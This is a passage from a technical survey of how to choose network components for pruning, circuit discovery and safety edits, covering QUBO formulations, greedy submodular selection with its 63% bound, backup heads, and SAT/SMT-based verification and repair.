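For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Benbaki and colleagues found a way to solve the problem without storing it. Like earlier researchers, they estimate the Hessian from a sample of n training examples, where n is at most about 1,000:

H ≈ (1/n) AᵀA.

Each row of A is the gradient of the loss on one example. The quadratic term of the surrogate then equals the squared length of A(w − w̄), divided by 2n. An algorithm can compute this from A alone, which has about a thousandth as many entries as H.

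The pruning problem becomes a regression with a limit on the number of non-zero weights:

minimise ½‖b − Aw‖² + (nλ/2)‖w − w̄‖²,

where b = Aw̄ − e and e is a vector of ones. Including e preserves the gradient term that other methods drop. The second part, with strength λ, keeps the new weights close to the old ones. CHITA, their algorithm, repeatedly takes a step that lowers this objective and then zeroes all but the largest weights, up to the permitted number. It pruned 80% of a network with 4.2 million weights in under a minute, whereas the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon takes hours on a network of that size. Like the earlier method, it does not prove that its selection is optimal.

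### A local model of a large change

The main weakness of the quadratic surrogate is that it describes the loss only near the trained weights, while removing a component is a large change. Benbaki and colleagues acknowledge that a good solution to their optimisation problem does not guarantee an accurate network, so they prune in stages. At each stage, the algorithm removes a few more weights, recomputes the gradients at the new weights, and builds a new surrogate.

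Rebuilding the surrogate in stages improved accuracy far more than switching between the two ways of solving it. When 90% of the weights were removed from ResNet20, an image classifier, the single-stage version retained 15.6% accuracy, the version with stages 79.3%, and the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon 13.7%. With 98% of the weights removed from the small digit classifier, the figures were 46.3%, 90.7% and 55.5%, respectively.

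Stages help less when the components are large. A developer can remove a layer's weights gradually, but a single attention head in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has about a million weights, and pruning sets them all to zero at once. Gradually closing the head's gate would allow several updates of the surrogate, though the mask must still end at 0 or 1. The approximation should be more accurate for edits that change weights only slightly than for pruning.

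### Extending the method to language models

Rosenberg and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7b, a language model with 7 billion weights, by block coordinate descent. This technique optimises a small block of variables at a time and holds the others fixed. It works as follows:

1. A ranking gives an initial mask. For Mistral they used Wanda, a score that combines the size of each weight with the size of the activations it multiplies.
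2. The method fixes the clearest cases, the weights with the most extreme scores, so that their status never changes.
3. At each step it picks a layer at random and selects 4,096 of the remaining weights there. Half are currently pruned and half are kept, and all are among those that the gradient score marks as most likely to be misplaced.
4. It estimates the gradient and Hessian for this block at the current weights, and simulated annealing solves the small quadratic problem.
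5. It applies the result and temporarily bars these weights from selection, so that later steps consider others.

Because each step recomputes the derivatives, the surrogate stays closer to the current network than a single expansion would. The method considered at most 12 million weights, about 0.2% of the model. With 70% of the weights removed, it raised average accuracy on seven language tasks by 7.7 points over the Wanda mask it started from. With 50% removed, the run took 7.9 days and brought no gain, although the pruned model was clearly worse than the original and so had room to improve.

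This result is also historical, but it matters for safety because interventions usually change few components. For example, the edit in *From Detection to Refusal* scaled 3% of the heads in each group, whereas joint selection has shown its clearest gains when 70% or more of the weights are removed. A selection of k components contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so interactions tend to matter less when the selection is small. They may still matter for heads or groups of neurons, which have larger individual effects than single weights, but experiments on weight pruning cannot settle whether they do.

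More recent methods avoid the Taylor expansion by choosing a different target. They measure how much the output of each layer changes, and the squared change is exactly quadratic in the mask. For a block whose channels write to a common output, *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the coefficients

Qᵢⱼ = (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) × average of yᵢyⱼ,

where yᵢ is the activation of channel i and Wᵢ is the vector through which it affects the output. The formula gives interactions a concrete meaning. If two channels are active together and push the output in similar directions, removing both does extra damage. If they push in opposite directions, the removals partly cancel. The same formulation can select attention heads, and other researchers have used pairwise terms to choose whole transformer blocks.

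Finding the best mask is hard even when the error is an exact quadratic function of the mask. *SparseSwaps* (2025) describes choosing the weights as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It therefore starts from an existing mask and repeatedly swaps one kept weight with one pruned weight, instead of using an integer-programming solver. Each accepted swap lowers the error, and a graphics card can process many rows of a weight matrix in parallel.

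For a safety intervention, preserving every layer's output is at best a proxy for utility. It does not identify which components produce the unwanted behaviour, so the developer would still need a separate term for the safety effect. Salloum and Ali's repair of reasoning loops shows that recorded activations can also supply a quadratic objective for changing behaviour.

### Turning the budget into a QUBO

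Some solvers, including quantum annealers, accept only problems without constraints. A developer must then build the budget into the objective to obtain a QUBO. The usual method adds a penalty for selecting any number of components other than k. *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery* (2025), which prunes neurons in a network for designing metal alloys, expands the penalty in this way. Up to a constant,

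λ(Σᵢ xᵢ − k)² = λ(1 − 2k) Σᵢ xᵢ + 2λ Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. In the worked example, any λ above 0.5 makes components 1 and 3 the overall minimum. With a smaller λ, removing one component or none costs less. A very large λ enforces the budget but can make it hard for an annealer to move between good masks, because each swap has to pass through a heavily penalised one.

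The penalty also adds a term for every pair of components, even if the original problem had few interactions. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (Orabi, Zagitov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding each removal instead. The reward is larger for larger components, and a binary search adjusts its overall strength γ until the solver removes the required number.

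Orabi and colleagues compared the penalty with the searched reward on 1,024 filters in an image network, each of which detects one pattern. The penalty produced 524,800 terms and took 72 seconds, while the reward produced 33,280 terms and took 32 seconds. The reward always hit the target number of filters, but the penalty sometimes missed it by one. However, the penalty's masks gave slightly better images.

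Searching for a reward value cannot reach every budget. In the worked example, suppose each removal earns the same reward γ. When γ is below 0.75, it is best to remove nothing, and when γ is between 0.75 and 2.5, it is best to remove components 1 and 3. No value of γ leads to removing exactly one component, because removing component 1 adds a penalty of 1 and then removing component 3 adds only 0.5. Negative interactions, which are the reason to select components jointly, can therefore make some budgets unreachable with this method.

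The main experiment removed 858 of 2,368 filters from a network that cleans up noisy photographs. Ranking filters by a gradient score gave an image quality of 34.81 decibels, and the full QUBO gave 35.07. A QUBO that used the same gradient score reached only 34.79. Adding another sensitivity score for individual filters raised this to 35.07, and adding measured similarities between filters gained less than 0.01. Orabi and colleagues did not test a plain ranking by the two scores together, which might have done just as well.

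Their main interaction term also contains little information about pairs. Its coefficient is the product of two filters' average absolute weights, following an earlier method whose quadratic part equals the square of the sum of the individual scores. If all filters are the same size and the budget is fixed, minimising that square selects the same filters as ranking them by score. A problem can therefore have millions of quadratic terms without representing the conflicts that would justify solving it.

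### Linear integer programs for circuit edges

Integer programming can also be useful when the objective has no interactions but the selection must satisfy structural rules. In a circuit, for example, an edge contributes nothing unless a chain of selected edges connects it to the model's input and output. The edges with the highest individual scores may not form a connected circuit.

Nikankin and colleagues gave each edge e a variable xₑ and each node v a variable yᵥ. They maximised the sum of the selected edges' scores under these constraints:

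- The circuit contains at most k edges.
- It includes the model's input and output nodes.
- An edge can be in the circuit only if both its end nodes are.
- Every selected node except the input has at least one selected incoming edge, and every one except the output has at least one selected outgoing edge.
- In one version, a minimum share of the budget goes to edges with positive scores, which help the model perform the task.

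This program describes only how components connect, whereas the integer encodings of a whole network in formal verification also describe what the components compute. Its objective and constraints are linear or easy to make linear, so an ordinary solver can find the optimal circuit for the given scores. The comparison method builds the circuit greedily, working backwards from the output and adding the top-ranked edges that feed the nodes already chosen.

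To measure faithfulness, the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes and compares their preference for the correct answer with the full model's. On the validation data, replacing only the greedy step gave these errors, where lower is better:

| Model and task | Greedy | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a sentence with the right name | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Qwen-2.5, same task | 0.025 | 0.024 |
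| Gemma-2, same task | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| Gemma-2, school science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 |

The integer program did better than the greedy method in three cases and worse in three. On a second measure, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well, it did better in only two of six cases. In the public test, the integer program combined with other improvements did better in four of six cases on each measure. One of these improvements was to discard edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. On the second measure, that filter beat the baseline in all six validation cases without an integer program.

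Nikankin and colleagues add that the program scales poorly as the number of edges grows. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares the combined method with rival entries on hidden test data. One rival averaged the edge scores from four methods. Both teams entered three of the same combinations of model and task, and the averaged scores did better on task performance in all three, with 2.43 against 1.89 on GPT-2, for example. The entry with the integer program had a lower faithfulness error in two of the three, by 0.01, and a higher one in the third, by 0.04. For circuits, then, improving the scores has helped at least as much as optimising the selection.

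## The case for greedy selection with a guarantee

Greedy selection takes into account the components already chosen when it picks the next one, so it responds to interactions that ranking ignores. With N components and a budget of k, it needs at most N × k evaluations of the objective. If the objective has diminishing returns, the resulting mask is also guaranteed not to score far below the best one. Whether a safety intervention has such an objective depends largely on whether the developer is choosing what to keep or what to remove.

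### Submodularity and the 63% bound

Let F(S) be the value of selecting the set of components S, with F(∅) = 0 for the empty set. The gain from adding component i is

F(i | S) = F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S).

The function F is submodular if F(i | S) ≥ F(i | T) whenever T contains all of S and i is outside T. In other words, a component never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one inside it. F is monotone if adding a component never lowers its value. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for any function with both properties,

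F(greedy selection) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F(best selection of k components),

which is about 63% of the best value.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the best selection of k components has value V and the greedy selection has reached v so far. Adding all k components of the best selection to the current one would bring its value to at least V. By submodularity, the gains from adding each one separately must sum to at least V − v, so at least one of them gains (V − v)/k or more. The greedy step picks the component with the largest gain, so it closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

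Few objectives for neural networks are exactly submodular. Das and Kempe extended the result to approximate cases in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) by introducing the submodularity ratio γ. Let F(S | L) be the gain from adding a whole group S to a selection L. Then γ is the largest number for which

γ × F(S | L) ≤ the sum of F(i | L) over all i in S

holds for every group S of up to k components and every L within the greedy selection. For a monotone function γ lies between 0 and 1, and a submodular function has γ = 1. A function with γ above 0 is weakly submodular. In the proof, each greedy step now closes at least γ/k of the gap, so the guarantee becomes 1 − exp(−γ). That is 39% of the best value at γ = 0.5, 10% at γ = 0.1 and nothing at γ = 0. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) derives similar bounds for faster variants, including one that tests only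 a random sample of candidates at each step.

### Choosing neurons that can reconstruct a layer

El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, applied this theory to pruning. Let A be the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per training example and one column per neuron, and let W be the weights that connect the layer to the next one. The next layer then receives the input AW. The method chooses a set S of k neurons to keep, and new weights W̃ for them, so as to reconstruct that input as closely as possible. The value of a selection is the part of the input it can reconstruct:

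F(S) = ‖AW‖² − min over W̃ of ‖AW − A_S W̃‖²,

where A_S keeps only the columns in S. The new weights compensate for the missing neurons. If a deleted neuron always fired half as strongly as a kept one, for example, the kept neuron can take over half of its outgoing weights.

For each neuron in the next layer, this is a linear regression with the kept neurons as predictors. An extra predictor never makes the best fit worse, so F is monotone. F is not submodular, because two predictors can improve the fit more together than the sum of their separate improvements. Suppose two neurons have activation vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the input to a neuron in the next layer is their difference, which has a squared length of 0.2. Either neuron alone can reproduce only 0.01 of this 0.2, while the pair reproduces all of it. The ratio of the summed separate gains to the joint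 gain is therefore 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

The ratio can be small but never exactly zero. If the remaining error is orthogonal to every neuron in a group, it is orthogonal to every combination of them, so the group can't reduce it either. Therefore, whenever a group would reduce the error, at least one of its members would reduce it alone, and greedy selection can find a neuron that reduces the error.

El Halabi and colleagues bound γ from below by a fraction that depends only on the activations:

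- The numerator is the smallest value of ‖Az‖² over vectors z of length 1 with at most 2k non-zero entries. It is close to zero if some neuron's activations are almost a combination of those of other neurons.
- The denominator is the largest value of ‖Az‖² over vectors z of length 1 with at most k + 1 non-zero entries.

The fraction is positive if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, which is likely when there are more training examples than neurons. But computing the fraction is NP-hard, so a developer usually knows at best that some guarantee exists, not whether the fraction is 50% or 0.5%.

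A second result bounds the squared error by exp(−γk/n) × ‖AW‖², where n is the number of neurons in the layer. The bound falls exponentially as the method keeps more neurons, but it is loose. Even with γ = 1 and every neuron kept, the bound is 37% of ‖AW‖², although the true error is zero.

The experiments pruned three small image classifiers, using 512 unlabelled images and no retraining. On LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, the best greedy variant and a ranking by the size of each neuron's weights gave these accuracies:

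| Reduction in size | Greedy, new weights | Ranking, new weights | Greedy, old weights | Ranking, old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.6% | 91.6% |
| 8 times | 94.4% | 93.6% | 36.4% | 53.9% |
| 32 times | 83.5% | 81.1% | 14.4% | 14.8% |

Greedy selection did better than simple ranking by up to 2.4 points when both methods computed new weights. It did worse with the old weights, because it had chosen neurons on the assumption that new weights would compensate for the ones removed. As with the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon, adjusting the remaining weights mattered far more than choosing them well. On the two larger classifiers, simple rankings with new weights nearly matched the greedy method at most sizes. Fine-tuning also removed the greedy method's lead on LeNet, where the ranking then reached 96.0% at a 32-fold reduction and the greedy method reached 95.4%.

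The guarantee doesn't explain these results well. In three layers of VGG11, one of the larger networks, the lower bound on γ was positive only when the method kept at most 1% to 6% of the channels, because overlapping image patches produce nearly dependent activations. The method still worked outside that range. This can happen because the bound can be zero even when returns clearly diminish, as with two identical neurons.

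### Greedy selection in language models

The closest use of the classical guarantee in a language model concerns experts. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, turn a mixture-of-experts model into an ordinary one by keeping a few experts per layer and joining them into a single feed-forward network. They greedily maximise

F(S) = log det(I + K_S/λ),

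where K_S is a matrix with one row and one column for each selected expert, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Each entry of K_S multiplies the similarity of two experts' outputs by the square root of the product of their importance scores. If an expert's diagonal entry in K_S/λ is 9, selecting it alone gives log 10 = 2.30. An equally important expert with unrelated outputs adds another 2.30, but an exact copy adds only 0.64. This function is monotone and submodular, so the 63% bound applies in full.

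The main test kept 8 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and briefly retrained the reduced model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 43.4% with greedy selection, 42.5% with ranking by the same importance scores, and about 37% with rankings by how often the model used each expert. Switching from usage to importance scores therefore helped several times as much as accounting for redundancy. Across models, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 7.1 points with 128 experts per layer to 4.3 with 64 and 1.6 with 32, though these models also differed in other ways. The bound applies only to the log-determinant, so it does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

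*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* uses greedy selection without a guarantee. Its quadratic objective assigns a cost Qᵢᵢ to removing channel i alone and an interaction 2Qᵢⱼ to each pair. At each step the algorithm removes the channel with the lowest value of

Qᵢᵢ + 2 × (the sum of Qᵢⱼ over the channels j already removed).

The 63% bound does not cover this algorithm, because some interactions are negative and the algorithm builds up the removed set. If every interaction were positive, keeping channels would have diminishing returns, and the bound would cover an algorithm that built up the kept set instead.

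Greedy selection still came close to the optimum in the layer the researchers checked, the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA2-7B, where its error was only slightly above the lower bound given by the best soft mask. Compared with ranking by Qᵢᵢ, it raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 54.9% at 30% pruning, and from 40.9% to 44.9% at 50%. Pruning the whole model took about three minutes. The researchers tested only perplexity and common-sense reasoning, and they acknowledge that these tests may miss changes in safety-related behaviour.

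Some papers use "greedy" in a different sense. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (Roux, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that outperforms "greedy heuristics that ignore the weight interactions". Those heuristics are closer to what this report calls ranking, so the result is not evidence against greedy selection with updated gains.

Related work on attention heads and steering offers less support. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) groups similar heads and keeps one from each group, which serves the same purpose as a diversity term but has no greedy bound. *ACPruner* (2026) proves the 63% bound for choosing which pieces of an image a model processes, not for choosing components. A brief search found no steering method with such a guarantee. In *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of vision-language models, the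 damage from masking the top-ranked heads levelled off as more were masked. That pattern alone is not evidence of submodularity, because lower-ranked heads would add less damage even if the heads' effects were additive.

### Backup heads

Suppose either of two heads can make a model comply with harmful requests. Ablating one changes nothing, since the other takes over, but ablating both stops the behaviour. If F(S) is the reduction in harmful compliance from ablating the set S, then

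F({1}) = 0, F({2}) = 0 and F({1, 2}) = 1.

The separate gains sum to 0 and the joint gain is 1, so γ = 0 and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Greedy selection can also fail badly in practice. If ablating head 3 and ablating head 4 each lower harmful compliance by 5 percentage points, greedy selection with a budget of two takes those heads and achieves a reduction of 10 points, while ablating heads 1 and 2 would have eliminated the behaviour. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects selects the same two heads as greedy selection.

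Now suppose the developer wants to preserve the behaviour and is choosing which heads to keep. Keeping head 1 preserves all of it, and keeping head 2 as well adds nothing. These are diminishing returns, and greedy selection succeeds at its first step.

This reversal holds in general. After a set S has been removed, the loss from also removing component i equals the gain from adding i back to what remains. As S grows, less remains, so diminishing returns for keeping components become increasing returns for removing them, and vice versa. A function can have diminishing returns in both directions only if the effects of its components add up exactly, in which case ranking components by effect is already optimal.

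### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such structures as logic gates. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads whose outputs are added and passed through a simple function. An OR gate needs only one working head, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Without head 1 | Without head 2 | Without both | Diminishing returns when removing? | Diminishing returns when keeping? |
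|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No, γ = 0 | Yes |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No, γ = 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes, exactly additive | Yes, exactly additive |

The OR gate represents the backup-head case, in which either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. In this toy model, a gradient-based ranking found neither head. A greedy method that deletes connections one by one found only one, and the search order determined which. It deleted the first head it tested because the output didn't change, then kept the second because the output by then depended on it. Finding one head is enough to explain the behaviour, but an intervention has to change both to remove it.

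To find gates in GPT2-small, Chen and colleagues ran the model on ordinary prompts and on altered ones that call for a different answer. "Noising" replaces one connection's activation in the ordinary run with its value from the altered run, which tests the effect of removing the connection. "Denoising" restores one ordinary activation in the altered run, which tests the effect of keeping it. They labelled a connection AND if it mattered only under noising, OR if it mattered only under denoising, and ADDER if it mattered under both.

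On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, they then deleted one or two connections into the same component. For OR gates, deleting one connection barely changed the model's output. For AND gates, deleting one did about as much damage as deleting two, while for ADDER gates the second deletion did considerably more damage. The connections in an OR gate nearly always came from heads that earlier research had found to perform the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually combined different functions.

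The greedy method found backups, labelled as OR connections, about as often as AND and ADDER connections, although ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. These proportions are approximate, because the labels depend on how many connections each test retains, and the other search methods found far fewer OR connections. The study covered three simple tasks about names, numbers and grammar, so it does not show how common backups are in the circuits behind refusal or harmful compliance.

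The study suggests that combining noising with denoising can help developers who want to remove a behaviour. Deleting circuits found this way damaged the task more than deleting circuits with the same number of connections found by noising alone. The improvement was largest for the gradient-based ranking, which misses OR gates entirely without denoising. A better measurement can therefore reveal backups without a more powerful solver.

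### Which interventions suit the guarantee

The guarantee is most useful when a developer is choosing what to preserve. One example is pruning a model while reconstructing each layer's output. Another would be choosing which neurons to freeze during unlearning so that the frozen neurons can still reconstruct the activations on ordinary text, though El Halabi and colleagues tested only pruning. In both cases the guarantee applies only to utility.

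Greedy selection is poorly suited to ablating components to stop a behaviour, because a single backup pair is enough to make γ zero. A developer could instead begin with every candidate ablated and repeatedly restore the one that brings back the least of the harmful behaviour. In the four-head example, this restores heads 3 and 4 and correctly leaves 1 and 2 ablated. But the 63% bound does not cover this procedure, and a model with all its candidate heads ablated may be too damaged for the measurements to be very informative.

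Steering and weight editing could have diminishing or increasing returns, and they may not even be monotone. In *From Detection to Refusal*, for example, adding the safety neurons to both groups of heads undid most of the gain. No bound in this section covers a non-monotone objective. The bounds also assume that the only constraint is the number of components, but a safety intervention usually has to limit lost utility too.

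A developer can test for the problem by measuring pairs of components. If two components have a large joint effect but almost no separate effects, γ is close to zero and the guarantee is useless for that objective. Finding no such pair in a sample is weaker evidence, because γ depends on the worst case among all groups of up to k components.

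## The case for SAT solvers and formal verification

The methods described so far test a selection on a sample of prompts or recorded activations, or on a surrogate built from them. A selection that passes may still fail on other prompts. Formal verification can prove that a changed network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. Related solvers can prove that no smaller selection would work. Researchers have obtained such proofs only for networks far smaller than a language model.

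### How a solver proves a statement about every input

A SAT solver returns "satisfiable" for the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", because the formula is true when a and c are true. An "unsatisfiable" result for another formula would amount to a proof that no assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. An SMT solver also accepts arithmetic conditions such as y > 3x.

To prove that a network has some property, a verifier searches for a counterexample. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

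p = ReLU(0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1)

q = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂)

y = 0.4p + 0.6q

ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. To check whether y is always below 0.3, the solver looks for permitted inputs that satisfy these equations and give y ≥ 0.3. The inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give y = 1.28, so the property is false. If the condition were y ≥ 1.3, the solver would find no solution, which would prove that y is below 1.3 for every permitted input.

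The ReLU function is what makes this search hard, because it isn't linear. ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020), in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, use a standard way to write it with linear constraints and one 0/1 variable. Let a be the neuron's input, h its output, and L and U lower and upper limits on a. Then

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a,

h ≤ Uz, h ≤ a − L(1 − z),

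and z = 0 or 1.

The variable z records whether the neuron is active. Suppose a = 2x − 1 and x lies between 0 and 2, so that L = −1 and U = 3:

| x | a | If z = 0 | If z = 1 | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 | h ≥ 0 and h ≤ −1, impossible | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | h ≥ 3 and h ≤ 0, impossible | h ≥ 3 and h ≤ 3 | 3 |

When z is 0 or 1, the constraints allow only the correct output, so a solver can branch on z as in any integer program. If it lets z take values between 0 and 1 to get a quick bound, the constraints become looser. At x = 1, for instance, they allow any output from 1 to 1.5, although the true output is 1.

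A neuron needs no 0/1 variable if its input is always positive or always negative in the region. A larger region leaves more neurons undecided, and n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. This is one reason verifiers usually work with small regions.

### Scoring critical neurons

ElAraby and colleagues used this encoding to choose neurons for pruning. They gave each neuron a score s between 0 and 1 and replaced a in the constraints with a − (1 − s) × max(U, 0). In the example above, at x = 2, a score of 1 leaves the output at 3, a score of 0.5 lowers it to 1.5, and a score of 0 reduces it to 0. The program minimizes the scores, with a penalty for misclassified images. It sets all the scores together, so they reflect how a change in one layer affects the next. The researchers then pruned every neuron whose score was below a threshold.

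The 0/1 variables in this program describe whether neurons are active. The selection itself comes from thresholding continuous scores, so the solver doesn't prove that the final mask is optimal. It also doesn't prove anything about new images. The researchers typically gave it only ten images, one per class, because each image needs its own copy of the variables.

The scores contained useful information. In a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, using them to prune 43% of the neurons lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 96.6%. Pruning the same number at random from each layer lowered it to 77.1%. But random pruning is a weak baseline, and the advantage nearly vanished in VGG-16, the largest network tested. There the researchers had to score each layer separately. After they retrained the pruned networks for one pass over the data, accuracy was 85.3% with score-based pruning and 85.0%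 with random pruning.

The researchers also compared their integer program with SNIP, which ranks connections by a gradient score. They used each method to prune an untrained image classifier, then trained the pruned network. The integer program removed 58% of the weights and reached 88.7% accuracy, while SNIP removed 55% and reached 88.8%. Encoding the whole network brought no clear gain over a simple ranking.

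### Repairing a network with an SMT solver

Verification checks a network whose weights are fixed. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, treat some of the weights as unknowns and ask an SMT solver a harder question:

Do values of the chosen weights exist such that, for every input in the region, the output meets the condition?

A simplified version of their one-neuron example shows why the choice of weights matters. Let n = ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 0.5. The network has two outputs, 0.5n and n, and the repair must make the first larger than the second for every x. Changing the weight 0.5 cannot achieve this, because both outputs are 0 at x = 0 whatever the weight is, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable". If the developer instead adds a bias b to the first output, the condition becomes b > 0.5n, and any b above 0.25 satisfies it for every x.

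Each free weight multiplies an activation that is also unknown, so the constraints are no longer linear. Cohen and Stricman used the solver Z3, whose underlying algorithm can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so they freed only one or two weights in most trials.

A separate search chooses which weights to free, and the solver only finds values for them. The search tries single weights, then either all pairs or only pairs built from the most successful single weights. To protect utility, the researchers also required that a minimum number of training points receive the correct label.

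They tested networks with 22 and 162 parameters that sort points on a plane into two classes. Each safety property required every point in a small diamond-shaped region to receive a particular class. The alternative was a loop that retrains the network on points from the region until a verifier finds it safe. Accuracy afterwards was as follows:

| Network | Property | SMT repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
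| 22 parameters | First | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 22 parameters | Second | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 22 parameters | Both | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 parameters | First | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 162 parameters | Second | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 162 parameters | Both | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The comparison favours the solver, because its figures are the best of many trials while each retraining figure comes from one run. Retraining took a few tens of seconds at most, whereas testing pairs of weights for the first property of the smaller network took more than 25 hours of solver time.

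These trials also show a clear interaction between parameters. When the repair had to keep at least 1,500 of 1,562 training points correct, the solver proved that none of the 22 parameters could fix the first property on its own, but 18 pairs could. Cohen and Stricman suggest saving time by discarding any weight that fails on its own, but here that rule would have discarded every successful pair.

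### Later methods for provable repair

A developer can choose the layers in advance and look for the smallest change to them, instead of trying many small sets of weights. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) split a network into parts and repair each with a verifier. In their toy example, the smallest repair to a single layer changes the weights by a total of 2.21, while a repair spread over two layers changes them by 2.11. Their method corrects a finite list of inputs, so it gives no guarantee about other inputs.

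*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the guarantee to whole regions with flat sides. A ReLU network divides such a region into pieces and is linear on each one, so a linear condition that holds at every corner of a piece holds throughout that piece. The repair doesn't move the boundaries between pieces, so enforcing the condition at every piece's corners guarantees it for the whole region.

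*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a safety goal. It repairs classifiers whose decision about a person changes when only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changes. For each biased example, the method first uses gradient descent to make the network's internal features more alike across the whole set of similar people. It then uses a mixed-integer program to change the last layer so that everyone in the set provably receives the same decision.

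The program relies on bounds for the features, and loose bounds can make it change more than necessary. In an example by Ma and colleagues, two hidden neurons can each reach 14, so simple bounds allow an output as low as −1.8. The true minimum is −0.6 because no input makes both neurons reach 14 at once. Ma and colleagues therefore use formulas that account for how the neurons depend on the inputs.

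Across four standard datasets, the method removed 95.9% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71.4% for the best alternative. The proof covers only the sets around the examples used for the repair, so the result on the full datasets was measured rather than proven. The method also doesn't choose which components to change, because the program always changes the last layer.

### Circuits with a proof of faithfulness

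Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification directly to selecting components. They look for a small circuit C that reproduces the output of the full model G. The components outside C still need values, and assigning them is called patching. Researchers often set these components to zero or to their average activation, then compare the circuit with the model on a few inputs.

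Hadad and colleagues replace this comparison with two conditions. A circuit is input-robust if, for every input z in the region,

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ,

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the model, δ is a tolerance, and the components outside C have fixed values. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a given input x stays within δ of the model's output on x whichever activations the outside components receive, provided that some input in the region produces those activations. Input robustness guards against changes in the input, and patching robustness against an arbitrary choice of patching values.

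Verifiers normally check one network, so the researchers join the model and the circuit into a single network with two sets of outputs. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. The researchers then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ.

The search starts with the full model and considers each component once. It removes the component if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit is still robust. The researchers compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs:

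| Image network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Proved circuit: size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | just over 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

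All the proved circuits were robust, as the method requires, but the sampled circuits often failed even though no input value could change by more than 0.015. Adding one to three components on average was enough to obtain a proof. The sampled search, however, took less than a second.

The guarantee requires more computation as the region grows. When the researchers increased the permitted change for MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, almost the whole network, and the search took 28 minutes.

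The MNIST circuits with proved patching robustness had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for those found with zero patching. Only 58% of the zero-patched circuits were robust. Setting a component to zero can give it a value it never has in normal operation, so the rest of the circuit may need extra components to compensate.

Each step of such a search verifies a slightly different network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that existing exact verifiers had to start again after every change. Yang and colleagues' solver instead checks whether parts of the old proof still hold, which made it up to several orders of magnitude faster when the property held both before and after the change. However, they designed it for small changes to weights, and removing a whole component is a large change.

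### A circuit that cannot shrink and the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit:

| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components |

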